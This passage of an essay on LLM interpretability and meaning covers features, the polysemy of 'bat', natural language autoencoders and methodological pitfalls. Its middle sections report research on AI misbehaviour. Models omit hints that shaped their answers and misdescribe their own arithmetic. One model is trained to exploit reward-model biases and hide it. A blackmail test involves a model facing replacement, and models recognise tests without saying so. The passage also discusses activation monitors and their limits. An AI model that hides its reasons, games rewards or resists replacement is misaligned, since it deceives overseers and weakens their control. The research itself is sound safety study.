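Here b is a constant, each d is a direction from a large learned dictionary, and each f is the strength of that direction in this activation. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises using many terms, so nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers call the items in the dictionary *features* and label them based on the texts in which they are active. In 2024 a team at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several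 languages and for pictures of it. When the team raised this feature's strength far above normal, the model described itself as the bridge.

The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature meets the conditions on information and use fairly well. Pictures activate it too, so it isn't tied to a string of letters. The experiment didn't test for error, and the researchers chose the label based on their own reading of the examples.

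In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how features affect one another in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, including some for smallness and some for opposites, while others were specific to the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a word for "little" in each language. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave a word for "cold". The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

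This suggests a good test for "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe this sort of ambiguity as a linguistic coincidence, and French has separate words, *chauve-souris* for the animal and *batte* for the cricket bat. If a feature is active for "bat" in English texts about caves and for *chauve-souris*, but not for *batte*, it can't stand for the English string. A sceptic could still say that it stands for a pattern of use that the English and French words have in common, since the test only compares text with text.

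### One vector or two for "bat"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point that a model has a single vector for "bat" holds only for the initial vector, before attention adjusts it to the surrounding words. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, suggests that this design combines two pictures of meaning that philosophers usually treat as opposed: each word has something like a standing meaning, and an adjusted meaning for each use. The initial vector corresponds to the standing meaning.

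Vectors that change with context might still fail to separate a word's senses, since any change of context changes them somewhat. *Perturbation* (2026) tested this with 20 ambiguous words and 100 sentences for each, divided equally among the senses. The method replaces the word in one sentence with an invented one, "glam", and traces how learning this replacement affects the model on other sentences. If the model treats two uses alike, what it learns about one should carry over to the other. The effects grouped the sentences by sense, and in three of the five models they did so more clearly than the activations at the best layer. Because the study used many sentences for each sense, the groups can't simply reflect the wording of one pair.

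Scott and colleagues showed that the distance between the two uses of "bank" grows in the middle layers, but they compared uses only in pairs. To check that word order wasn't responsible, they also measured words like "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of a Llama model, the median distance was 0.55 between two senses of a word and 0.22 in these control sentences. But the control sentences mostly reuse the same words. A better comparison would be two uses of the *same* sense in unrelated sentences, such as a steep bank and a muddy one, which might also be some distance apart.

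Their swaps give evidence about whether the model uses the difference. In the late layers, moving the activation for "bank" between sentences changed the predictions almost completely. But the model computes its prediction after "bank" from the activation at "bank", so by the final layer, moving the activation is bound to change the prediction. The middle layers are more informative, because the rest of the network can still draw on the original "steep" or "local" and correct the swap. In those layers, between 66 and 79 per cent of the most likely tokens for unrelated senses still followed the swapped-in activation, compared with 23 to 34 per cent in the early layers.

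So the models do use the activation at an ambiguous word. But the swap moves the whole activation, including anything it carries about "steep" besides the sense of "bank". This matters because two uses can remain well apart inside a model without making much difference to what it predicts. In another experiment, the team set the activations of one layer at a time to zero and measured how much of the difference between the two uses remained. In Llama, the distance between the activations shrank by no more than about 15 per cent, while the difference between the predictions almost disappeared.

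The test sentences for "bat" were "The brown bat hangs upside down" and "The wooden bat hits balls hard". No model passed the checks on this pair, possibly because the predictions right after "bat" had to differ clearly and cricket bats can also be brown. The evidence for this word is therefore indirect. In a full test following Harding's steps, researchers would train a probe on sentences about wildlife and cricket. They would then shift only the part of the internal state that the probe identifies as the animal towards the sports equipment, and see whether a story about a bat in a window changed from rescuing it to returning it to its owner. They would also look for errors, such as a story in which a cricket bat falls asleep, and see whether correcting the internal state corrected the story.

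A positive result would largely meet Stone and Stojnić's requirement for an internal item tied to only one of the two nouns spelled "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye, however, require a thought about bats.

### Would it be an implicit intention?

On their definition, a speaker implicitly intends to communicate a proposition when her thought of that proposition explains what she says. Suppose a chatbot prints "A bat is stuck in the window" during a conversation about wildlife. To meet the definition, the chatbot would need a state that stands for the animal and a way to combine that state with a representation of being stuck in the window, and the combination would have to cause the printed words.

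Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard for implicit beliefs requires only internal units that vary with the parts of some system, and the Othello network seems to have something like one such unit for each square. They say that a model's implicit beliefs can only be about correlations between tokens, but no token in the lists of moves gave the colour of a disc. They could answer that the network merely keeps a useful summary of the moves, but then they would have to explain why a person who had learned the game from the same lists, and kept track of the discs in her head, had beliefs about a board.

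There is also some evidence about how models combine such states. A model that has active states for *bat*, *window* and *stuck* still has to register whether the bat or the window is stuck. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which language models solved such problems by adding a shared marker, a "binding ID", to the activations for a thing and its attribute. The experiments used specially designed tasks, so they don't show that a model does this whenever it writes a sentence.

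The largest gap concerns timing. The experiments on word senses show what happens once "bat" is already in a sentence that researchers wrote, whereas an intention has to exist before the word and help to cause it. In one relevant case from Anthropic's 2025 work, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line. When the researchers suppressed them, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So a state can help to cause a word several tokens later. But the model may have picked "rabbit" largely for its sound, and it could have the word ready without having a thought about rabbits.

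Researchers could run a similar test for "bat" using the French words *chauve-souris* (the animal) and *batte* (the cricket bat). They could find the state that precedes "bat" when the chatbot is writing about wildlife, transfer it to a conversation in French, and see whether it leads to *chauve-souris*. They could then do the same with the state from a conversation about cricket and see whether it leads to *batte*. If both transfers worked, the state would have specified the kind of bat before the chatbot produced a word for it.

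Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still repeat that a model trained on English* would have had the same states, so nothing in the states themselves makes them about animals. That objection applies however many vectors a model has for "bat", and no experiment on the model's activations can answer it. An answer has to come from the history of the words or from the kind of selection that Mollo and Millière describe. Someone who accepts either answer can say that the state is about bats, but only partly because of facts about the model itself.

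They could also appeal to the randomness of the output, since the chatbot, unlike Sita when she gives directions, might as easily have printed the opposite. Researchers can test this reply by letting the model continue the same conversation a hundred times and counting how many continuations agree. If nearly all of them have an animal stuck in the window, even in different words, the model is more like Sita than Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow. If the continuations differ on what is in the window, the reply succeeds for that output.

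Their example is a sentence containing the word "bat" with no text before it. When the model produces the word, it may have no state that favours either kind of bat, or it may have weak states for both. It could then produce "bat" without an implicit intention to communicate anything about either kind, even if it has such an intention when it produces the same sentence in a conversation about wildlife.

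## Putting a model's internal states into words

Before a chatbot prints "bat", it may already have an internal state that specifies the animal. A plain English description of that state would be the most convenient evidence of it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a *chain of thought*, which may provide such a description, and a second model can generate one from the first model's activations. Language models write both kinds of text, so anyone who relies on the text has to ask what it means as well as whether it is true.

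### Written reasoning

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the bat stuck in her window is an animal or a cricket bat, and adds that she thinks it is the animal. The chatbot writes that bats often get into houses at dusk, so it is probably the animal. This argument is sensible, but if the chatbot would have argued for the cricket bat if she had suggested that, its answer depended on her suggestion, which the argument doesn't mention. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it accurately reflects what produced the answer. Someone can understand and agree with every sentence of a chain of thought without knowing whether it is faithful.

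The text can also help produce the answer without describing how the model works. A model processes the tokens it has already written, so it can use intermediate results in later steps, much as a person doing long division uses the figures she has written down. The text has to contain much of the work if a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing, but if the problem is easy, the model may compute the answer first and then write an argument for it.

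Early experiments tested faithfulness by planting cues. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions in which something irrelevant pointed to one option. For instance, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A), or the user hinted at a wrong answer. Such cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, yet the written reasoning almost never mentioned them and instead gave other grounds for the wrong option.

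In 2025 Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, but models also give false accounts of how they reached an answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku that same year how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the units, carry the one and add the tens. Inside the network, however, they found one pathway that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit.

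In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a hidden influence on a newer model. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after a system prompt with a formula that rewarded only even ones. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The effect is fragile, since it depends on the size of the reward and does not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment shows that such an influence is possible in a 2026 model, but not how common it is.

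There are also signs that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for detecting problems than GPT-5.6 Sol's was. The best reason for trusting a chain of thought is that the model couldn't have solved the problem without it, and this reason applies to fewer problems as models improve. Neither finding shows, however, that the newer models' written reasoning is false.

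### From an activation to a text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, generate descriptions directly from activations, using what they call a *natural language autoencoder*. Sparse autoencoders leave researchers with a list of features to label, but this method produces sentences. It uses two models, both of which start as copies of the *target*, the model that the researchers want to understand. Each round of training has four steps:

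1. The researchers run the target on a text and save the activation h at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They rescale it to length 1.
2. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with h in place of the vector for one of the prompt's tokens. It writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The *reconstructor* receives z, but not h, and computes a vector ĥ.
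4. The researchers measure the error, ‖h − ĥ‖², and adjust both models. They change the reconstructor's weights so that z leads to a vector closer to h. They train the verbalizer by reinforcement, which makes explanations with small errors more probable.

Nobody grades the explanations for truth, because nobody knows independently what the activation represents. The team reports the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

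1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄, whatever the explanation, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Training can't start from plain copies of the target, because the verbalizer would write nonsense, having never received a late activation in place of a word. The team therefore first trains both models on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a snippet of text and lists what a language model must be "thinking about" where the snippet ends. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, which the four steps then raise to between 0.6 and 0.8.

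The team tried the method on the rhyme in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had an active feature for "rabbit" before it began the second line. At the end of the first line, the explanation for Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit several times. It also quoted lines that were not in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer."

### Could the two models share a private code?

A good score shows that the explanations carry information about the activations. If they carried none, the reconstructor could do no better than return the average. But it doesn't follow that an explanation is true when a person reads it as English, because the two models could be using English words in a code of their own. Here is a simple one:

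| Activation computed for | Ordinary verbalizer writes | Swapped verbalizer writes | Both reconstructors rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal | "a flying mammal" | "sports equipment" | The activation for the animal |
| The cricket bat | "sports equipment" | "a flying mammal" | The activation for the cricket bat |

Both pairs of models get the same score, but the swapped explanations would mislead every human reader. The same is true of any one-to-one exchange of explanations. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and π the exchange. If the verbalizer outputs π(V(h)) instead of V(h), and the reconstructor first undoes the exchange, it computes R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h)), so the error stays the same for every activation. This is like shifting the names of the three cities, except that here the English reading has a special status. The explanations are for people who read English,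 so they fail if the models use the words with different meanings.

Something like this happened in early runs without the summaries, when some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the score kept rising. Starting from the summaries gives the two models English as a common language, and the team also penalizes the verbalizer for drifting from its earlier way of writing. A complete swap is then unlikely, because training changes the models gradually. If the verbalizer began to call animals sports equipment before the reconstructor had adapted, the errors would grow and training would reverse the change.

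The summaries introduce their own bias, however. Opus 4.5 wrote them from the text, without seeing any activations, and the team admits that it used a leading prompt, asking what a model must be thinking about. The verbalizer therefore learns from the start to write as if it were describing a model's thoughts. Words like "expecting" or "planning" in its later explanations are not independent evidence that the target expects or plans anything.

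### Rewording and editing the explanations

If an explanation contained a code that depended on exact words or their order, rewording or reordering the explanation would destroy the code. The team paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. Each change lowered the score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code hidden in spelling, order or the choice of synonyms.

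It is much weaker evidence against the code in the table. A paraphrase might turn "sports equipment" into "gear for playing games", and a reconstructor that interpreted the original phrase as the animal might well interpret the new one the same way. The code might well survive the French translation too, since Claude models share many features between languages.

Two more drastic changes lowered the score substantially. One compressed the explanation into two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. The team reasonably attributes the drop to lost information. But contradictory claims can't all be true, so if removing some of them makes the reconstruction worse, the reconstructor is using information from sentences that a reader should not believe. For example, the explanation of the rhyme suggests several different endings for the poem. Together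 they may reflect a range of continuations that the target could produce, even if each is wrong as a prediction.

Editing an explanation is a better test for swapped meanings. In the explanation of the rhyme, the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the target's activation at the end of the first line. When the added difference was large enough, the target stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. If the two models had been using "mouse" for some other animal, that animal should have appeared in the poem.

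The intervention worked only about half the time, and it sometimes produced odd lines about "a mouse in a house of a cat". When the team replaced Opus 4.6's activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the model did not change its rhyme. Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the added vector might have made that word more likely regardless of what the explanation was about.

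The experiment with odd and even numbers avoided that last problem. The explanations mentioned that the model would get a reward for even numbers, and the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty". The resulting vector made Opus 4.6 give odd numbers much more often, and worked better than a random vector. The edit added no new number for the model to print, so the vector was not just promoting a word from the text. The explanation seems to have captured something that influenced the model's choice of number.

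The experiment doesn't quite show that the activation represented the proposition that even numbers earn a reward, rather than just the concepts *even* and *reward*. A general shift from good to bad could also turn the model away from even numbers, whatever the activation represented about them. A useful control would be to make the same edit to an explanation that mentions a reward for something else, and see whether the resulting vector has the same effect.

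Evidence from outside the autoencoder also counts against a private code. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples. They discovered this by reading "Russian" in its ordinary sense, and neither model would be expected to encode this fact about the training data for their benefit.

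### False sentences that help

Even if the two models use words in their ordinary English senses, they can still write falsehoods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check the explanations' claims about the text the target was reading. Many were false, and the proportion stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. For example, one explanation correctly said that a text was about Korean historical records but wrongly said that it mentioned a source called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*.

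The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but relevant claim worsened it more than deleting an irrelevant one. The sentence that mentions the Korean source is false, but the mention helps the reconstructor because it points to the right subject. Reconstruction therefore rewards a verbalizer for relevant claims as well as true ones.

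A claim that is false of the text could still be true of the activation, because the target model might have represented the text incorrectly. If this were the usual reason for false claims, they should matter about as much to the reconstruction as true ones. They matter less, which suggests that many of them come from the verbalizer rather than the activation, although the trend is noisy and is weak evidence about any single claim. The team gives more weight to claims that recur in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens, because such claims are more often true.

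An explanation can also leave out something important and still score well. At a score of 0.7, it fails to account for 30 per cent of the variation. The error measure can miss differences in meaning too. If h and ĥ both have length 1, ‖h − ĥ‖² is exactly twice their cosine distance, and Scott and colleagues found that cosine distance only partly captured the difference between two senses of "bank" in a model's late layers. A reconstructed activation for "bat" might therefore be close to the original by this measure but lead to predictions about cricket instead of wildlife. Researchers could check this by putting the reconstructed activation into the target model and comparing its predictions with the original ones.

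### Whose knowledge is it?

The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can add things that it knows but the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe is much less able to do this. The problem is clearest in a test of whether the method can uncover a hidden motive.

Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about an Oxford study of *reward models*, the systems that score answers during training. The study supposedly found that all reward models share 52 odd preferences, including one for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these and to hide this. An AI agent then had to discover that the model was exploiting what it had learned about these preferences. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, agents that could use the explanations succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the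 time without access to the training data. Agents with other interpretability tools but no explanations succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time.

Some explanations named the Oxford study, although the text used to train the autoencoder never mentioned it. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained information about the study. When it writes "known reward model biases", that information could come from the activation, or from the verbalizer's weights when the activation suggests chocolate. The difference may not matter to an auditor, because either way the explanation reveals a fact about how the model was made, but it matters to someone who wants to know what that particular activation represents.

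Some evidence suggests that the verbalizer doesn't rely only on its own memory. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular preferences but not reward models. Earlier work with a different method also found features for reward-model bias near the middle but not later. If the verbalizer were relying only on its memory, the choice of layer should have made less difference.

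The opposite problem would arise if an activation contained information that no verbalizer could put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue that models have a privileged set of representations that they can report and use flexibly in reasoning, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. A verbalizer may be better at describing these representations than the automatic processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger, even if other methods could detect it.

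### Detecting a suspicion that the model doesn't mention

Anthropic tests its models in staged situations before releasing them. In one, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair, and the researchers check whether it blackmails him. The result means less if the model has recognised the test. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but an explanation of its internal state read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

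To measure this, the team generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as *aware* if any of them referred to a test. By this measure, Anthropic reports awareness on 26 per cent of the problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Of 16 evaluations, 10 had a rate above 5 per cent, and in 7 of those the models' own writing contained no mention of a test.

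No one can directly observe whether the model represents its situation as a test, so the team changed things that should affect whether it does. The rate tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to look more like real requests. It rose when they pushed the activations towards those of a model that has read that it is being tested, and fell when they pushed them the other way. These results are good evidence that the explanations track something related to testing.

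It is less clear that they track a belief. One explanation that counted as aware mentioned only that the text was consistent with the format of SWE-bench. A teacher can recognise that a pupil's question comes from an old exam paper without thinking that she herself is taking an exam. The number of aware responses also doesn't measure the strength of any such belief, and the team recommends using it only to compare evaluations or conditions. In the blackmail test, the written reasoning mentioned a test more often than the explanations did, so reading activations can miss things that appear in the chain of thought.

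### How far Anthropic relies on these tools

In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the worry that reading outputs and chains of thought will catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning internally. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems, and wants to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

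Lindsey says the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The team does not yet consider such monitors reliable enough to be a main defence, but they can catch problems that monitoring a model's writing would miss. Anthropic also reports that it used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deploying them. The computation required limited how widely Anthropic could use the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described in May. It generated about 500 tokens for every activation, so explaining every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens was impractical.

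A monitor can be useful even if many of its explanations are wrong in detail, as long as they mention cheating much more often when a model is cheating, because an investigator can then look for other evidence. But an explanation can show whether "bat" meant the animal in a particular output only if it is right about the activation it describes and that activation helped produce the word.

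## How an interpretation of a model can go wrong

Suppose a researcher reports that she has found the part of a language model that stands for bats (the animal). Her method might have produced this result even if the model had no such part. The part might also be one of several that pass her tests equally well. Or she may have mistaken a convenient summary of what many parts do for one of those parts, much as someone might mistake the average family for a real one.

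### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found areas of its brain that seemed to respond. A scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small cubes, and the analysis tests each one separately. If each test has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, about 130 cubes will seem active even if none are. According to Science News' *Trawling the brain*, the active areas disappeared when the researchers added a statistical check for such false alarms.

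For a neural network, the equivalent of the dead fish is a copy with the same design but random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which the usual methods, including probes, sparse autoencoders and even some that rely on interventions, gave plausible explanations of such networks. In the paper's demonstration, a simple probe on an untrained BERT did better than chance at telling whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

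The probe succeeded because random weights scramble a sentence without destroying all the information in it, whereas the salmon result arose by chance. A sentence containing "dreadful" still produces different activations from one containing "delightful", and a probe can learn the difference. Its success does not show that the network had computed the reviewer's opinion.

The remedy the paper proposes is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If there are B copies, and k of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

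p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random weights rarely do as well as the trained ones. If none of 100 copies with random weights matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or just under 0.01.

On the film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 randomised copies. When the probe had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. A third test, on a small Pythia model, measured how well a probe could recover the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial vectors already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. After those vectors had passed through layers with random weights, the figure was still about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by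 the last layer. A researcher who probed only that layer would find a rough map of the world, but most of it was already present in the initial vectors.

When a probe fails this test, its accuracy is not evidence that the trained layers computed anything. The layer may still contain the information, since much of what a probe needs to identify a noun is already in the tokens and remains after they pass through random layers.

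A probe that separates "bat" in sentences about wildlife from "bat" in sentences about cricket would also need to be compared with a probe trained on an untrained network. Even in an untrained network, attention mixes the vectors for words like "cave" or "wicket" into the one for "bat", so a probe could probably tell the two senses apart. The Othello researchers made this comparison, and their probes were wrong far more often on the untrained network.

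In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders, using models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on trained and randomised versions of each model and had another language model write labels for a sample of the features. That model then used each label to judge which tokens had activated the feature. In the larger models, labels for the randomised models' features scored about as well as labels for the trained models' features. The scores fell to about chance only when the team replaced the token vectors with random noise, drawn afresh each time a token appeared.

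Features in the randomised networks, however, tended to respond to a single token or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. Even if a feature for the string "bat" scores well, it is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything about bats. A feature that responds to both "bat" and the French *chauve-souris* would be much better evidence.

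### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

Passing the random-network test shows that the network learned something in training, but researchers can still disagree about what it learned. Take the function XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Both procedures always give the same answer, so researchers can't tell from a network's answers alone which one it uses.

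Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether examining a network's internals would settle such questions. They used networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. Researchers usually look for an explanation in one of two ways. They can find a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what its units compute. Or they can start with a procedure and search the network for internal states that match its steps.

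Neither strategy produced a single explanation. For a network trained on XOR, the team found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour, and each could be read as a set of logical steps in an average of 535.8 ways, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. When they started from a procedure instead, they found 159 ways to map it onto the network. Larger networks had even more explanations.

The conflict is a little smaller than it looks from these numbers. Calling part of a network a circuit in this sense means claiming that it can produce the behaviour by itself, and that can be true of several parts at once. Two circuits conflict only when someone claims that one of them is *how* the network does the task.

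*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has an even smaller example. A network receives a 0 or a 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy this input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test the explanation that A does the work, a researcher switches B off and finds that the output is still right. But the explanation that B does the work passes the same kind of test. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help, because they are equally simple. What does help is to force one unit to 0 in the complete network and compare the result with what each explanation predicts:

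| When the input is 1 | Network's output | Prediction if only A matters | Prediction if only B matters | Prediction if both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Force A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Force B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the explanation that includes both units gets every row right.

Large networks have many backup routes. Disabling a component sometimes barely changes the output because other components compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect. Suppose a researcher disables the attention heads that link "bat" to "cave", and the model still writes about an animal. She might conclude that the heads had nothing to do with the sense of the word, when another route from "wings" had taken over. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which intervention will expose the other routes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that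 researchers report all the explanations that fit, not just the one their method returned.

This differs from the indeterminacy that Quine and Davidson described, which no further evidence could remove, as in the example of the three cities. The rival circuits fit the tests that researchers have run so far, but how A and B are wired is a fact about the network that one more experiment would reveal.

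Some of the 535.8 readings may be closer to real indeterminacy, though. To read a unit as a logical step, a researcher has to decide which of its activations count as true and which as false. In the AND gate example, reversing this choice turned "and" into "or", and no intervention on the gate can show which choice is right. So experiments can determine which parts of a network produce its output without determining what those parts represent.

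### Is a feature a thing?

In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) accuse interpretability research of a more basic error, *reification*, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a tangible thing.

Their main comparison is with intelligence testing. In the early twentieth century the psychologists Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt used factor analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few numbers that capture most of the pattern. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a single number can summarise much of the variation in their scores. Spearman and Burt took that number to measure one real thing, intelligence. In *The Mismeasure of Man*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that the method will produce such a number from any set of variables. As Weatherby and colleagues put it, one could get a factor from data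 on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews. That factor would correctly summarise the data, but it would not measure any real thing.

They describe sparse autoencoders as a modern form of factor analysis. The comparison is partly right. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) explains that an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses an activation into fewer numbers, works much like principal component analysis, a close relative of Spearman's method. A sparse autoencoder can have more features than the activation has numbers, because it uses only a few features at a time. It therefore produces a large dictionary of features, whereas Spearman wanted a single factor. This difference doesn't answer Gould's objection. Heap and colleagues' results support the objection, since their autoencoders produced features with high-scoring labels from networks that had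 learned nothing.

Weatherby and colleagues also complain that researchers leave the labelling to language models. They quote some poor results from later experiments by other teams, in which the word "In" got the label "space followed by a capital letter 'T' or 'D'", and "Homer takes us on an epic journey" got "numeric values and related words". They regard the Golden Gate Bridge feature as a cherry-picked exception.

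The comparison with intelligence testing, however, leaves out interventions. Spearman could not increase a pupil's general intelligence and see whether her marks improved. Researchers can do something like this with a feature, and the label sometimes predicts the result. In Anthropic's experiment with opposites, replacing the features for smallness with features for heat changed the answer to "cold". If the labels were only stories about correlations, there would be no reason to expect that answer. Weatherby and colleagues mention the experiment in which Claude described itself as the bridge, but they say it shows a foothold for controlling a model rather than real interpretation. That conclusion is hasty, because researchers could use their interpretation to predict the answer in the experiment with opposites.

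Even so, using a feature to control a model's output doesn't prove that the feature is a single component. A government can raise the average family's income by cutting taxes, and may predict the rise quite accurately, but no such family exists. Similarly, changing a model's activations along one direction might affect a hundred separate processes, each of which makes words about bridges slightly more likely. To show that these processes form a unit, researchers would need to find that the model uses them together, at the strengths that normally occur, in situations other than the ones they used to choose the label.

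There is also no fixed number of features to find. An autoencoder may return one feature for bats, or separate ones for fruit bats and bats in attics, depending on the settings researchers choose. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay from within the field, questions whether a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model. It suggests that activations could be built from basic units, many of which don't match any concept people would find easy to interpret.

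The charge of reification is fair when someone presents a dictionary of features as an inventory of a model's concepts. It is much weaker against a specific claim about one feature that has survived a test it could have failed. Testing also matters to the comparison Weatherby and colleagues draw with Allan Brooks, who came to believe during three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT that he had invented a new area of mathematics. They ask how his method differs from having a chatbot explain what a feature means. It doesn't differ much if nobody tests the explanation, but it does if someone tests it with an experiment that could have produced the wrong word.

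### Several correct ways to divide a network

Researchers might avoid some of these mistakes by being clearer about what they claim. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a model, such as a direction in its activations, and for something in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the *vehicle* of a representation and what it stands for its *content*. Using one word for both makes reification easy. A researcher who finds a direction in the activations has found a vehicle, but if she calls it "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", she may seem to have established its content as well.

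Williams and colleagues also reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one. The level that matters depends on what they want to explain. On this view, it isn't a problem that one dictionary has a single feature for bats and another has several, since the coarse one may be better for predicting what a story will be about and the fine one for predicting its details. This answers the charge of reification by giving up the claim that one decomposition is the true one. Not every decomposition is acceptable, however, because a dictionary that would look just as good on a random network gives us no information about what the model learned.

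Work on belief offers evidence that philosophy can improve interpretability experiments. In 2023 two teams reported that they could use probes on a model's activations to classify statements as true or false, and one team described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the probes did not generalise well. They also argued that a state is a belief only if it affects the system's behaviour in a way that fits its content. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets to address the generalisation problem and used interventions to test whether the states they found affected the model's behaviour.

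Early studies of introspection in language models checked only whether models' reports about themselves were accurate, but a model could give accurate reports by relying on what it had learned about language models in general. After a philosopher raised this problem, a joint study set a stricter test, in which a model had to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs.

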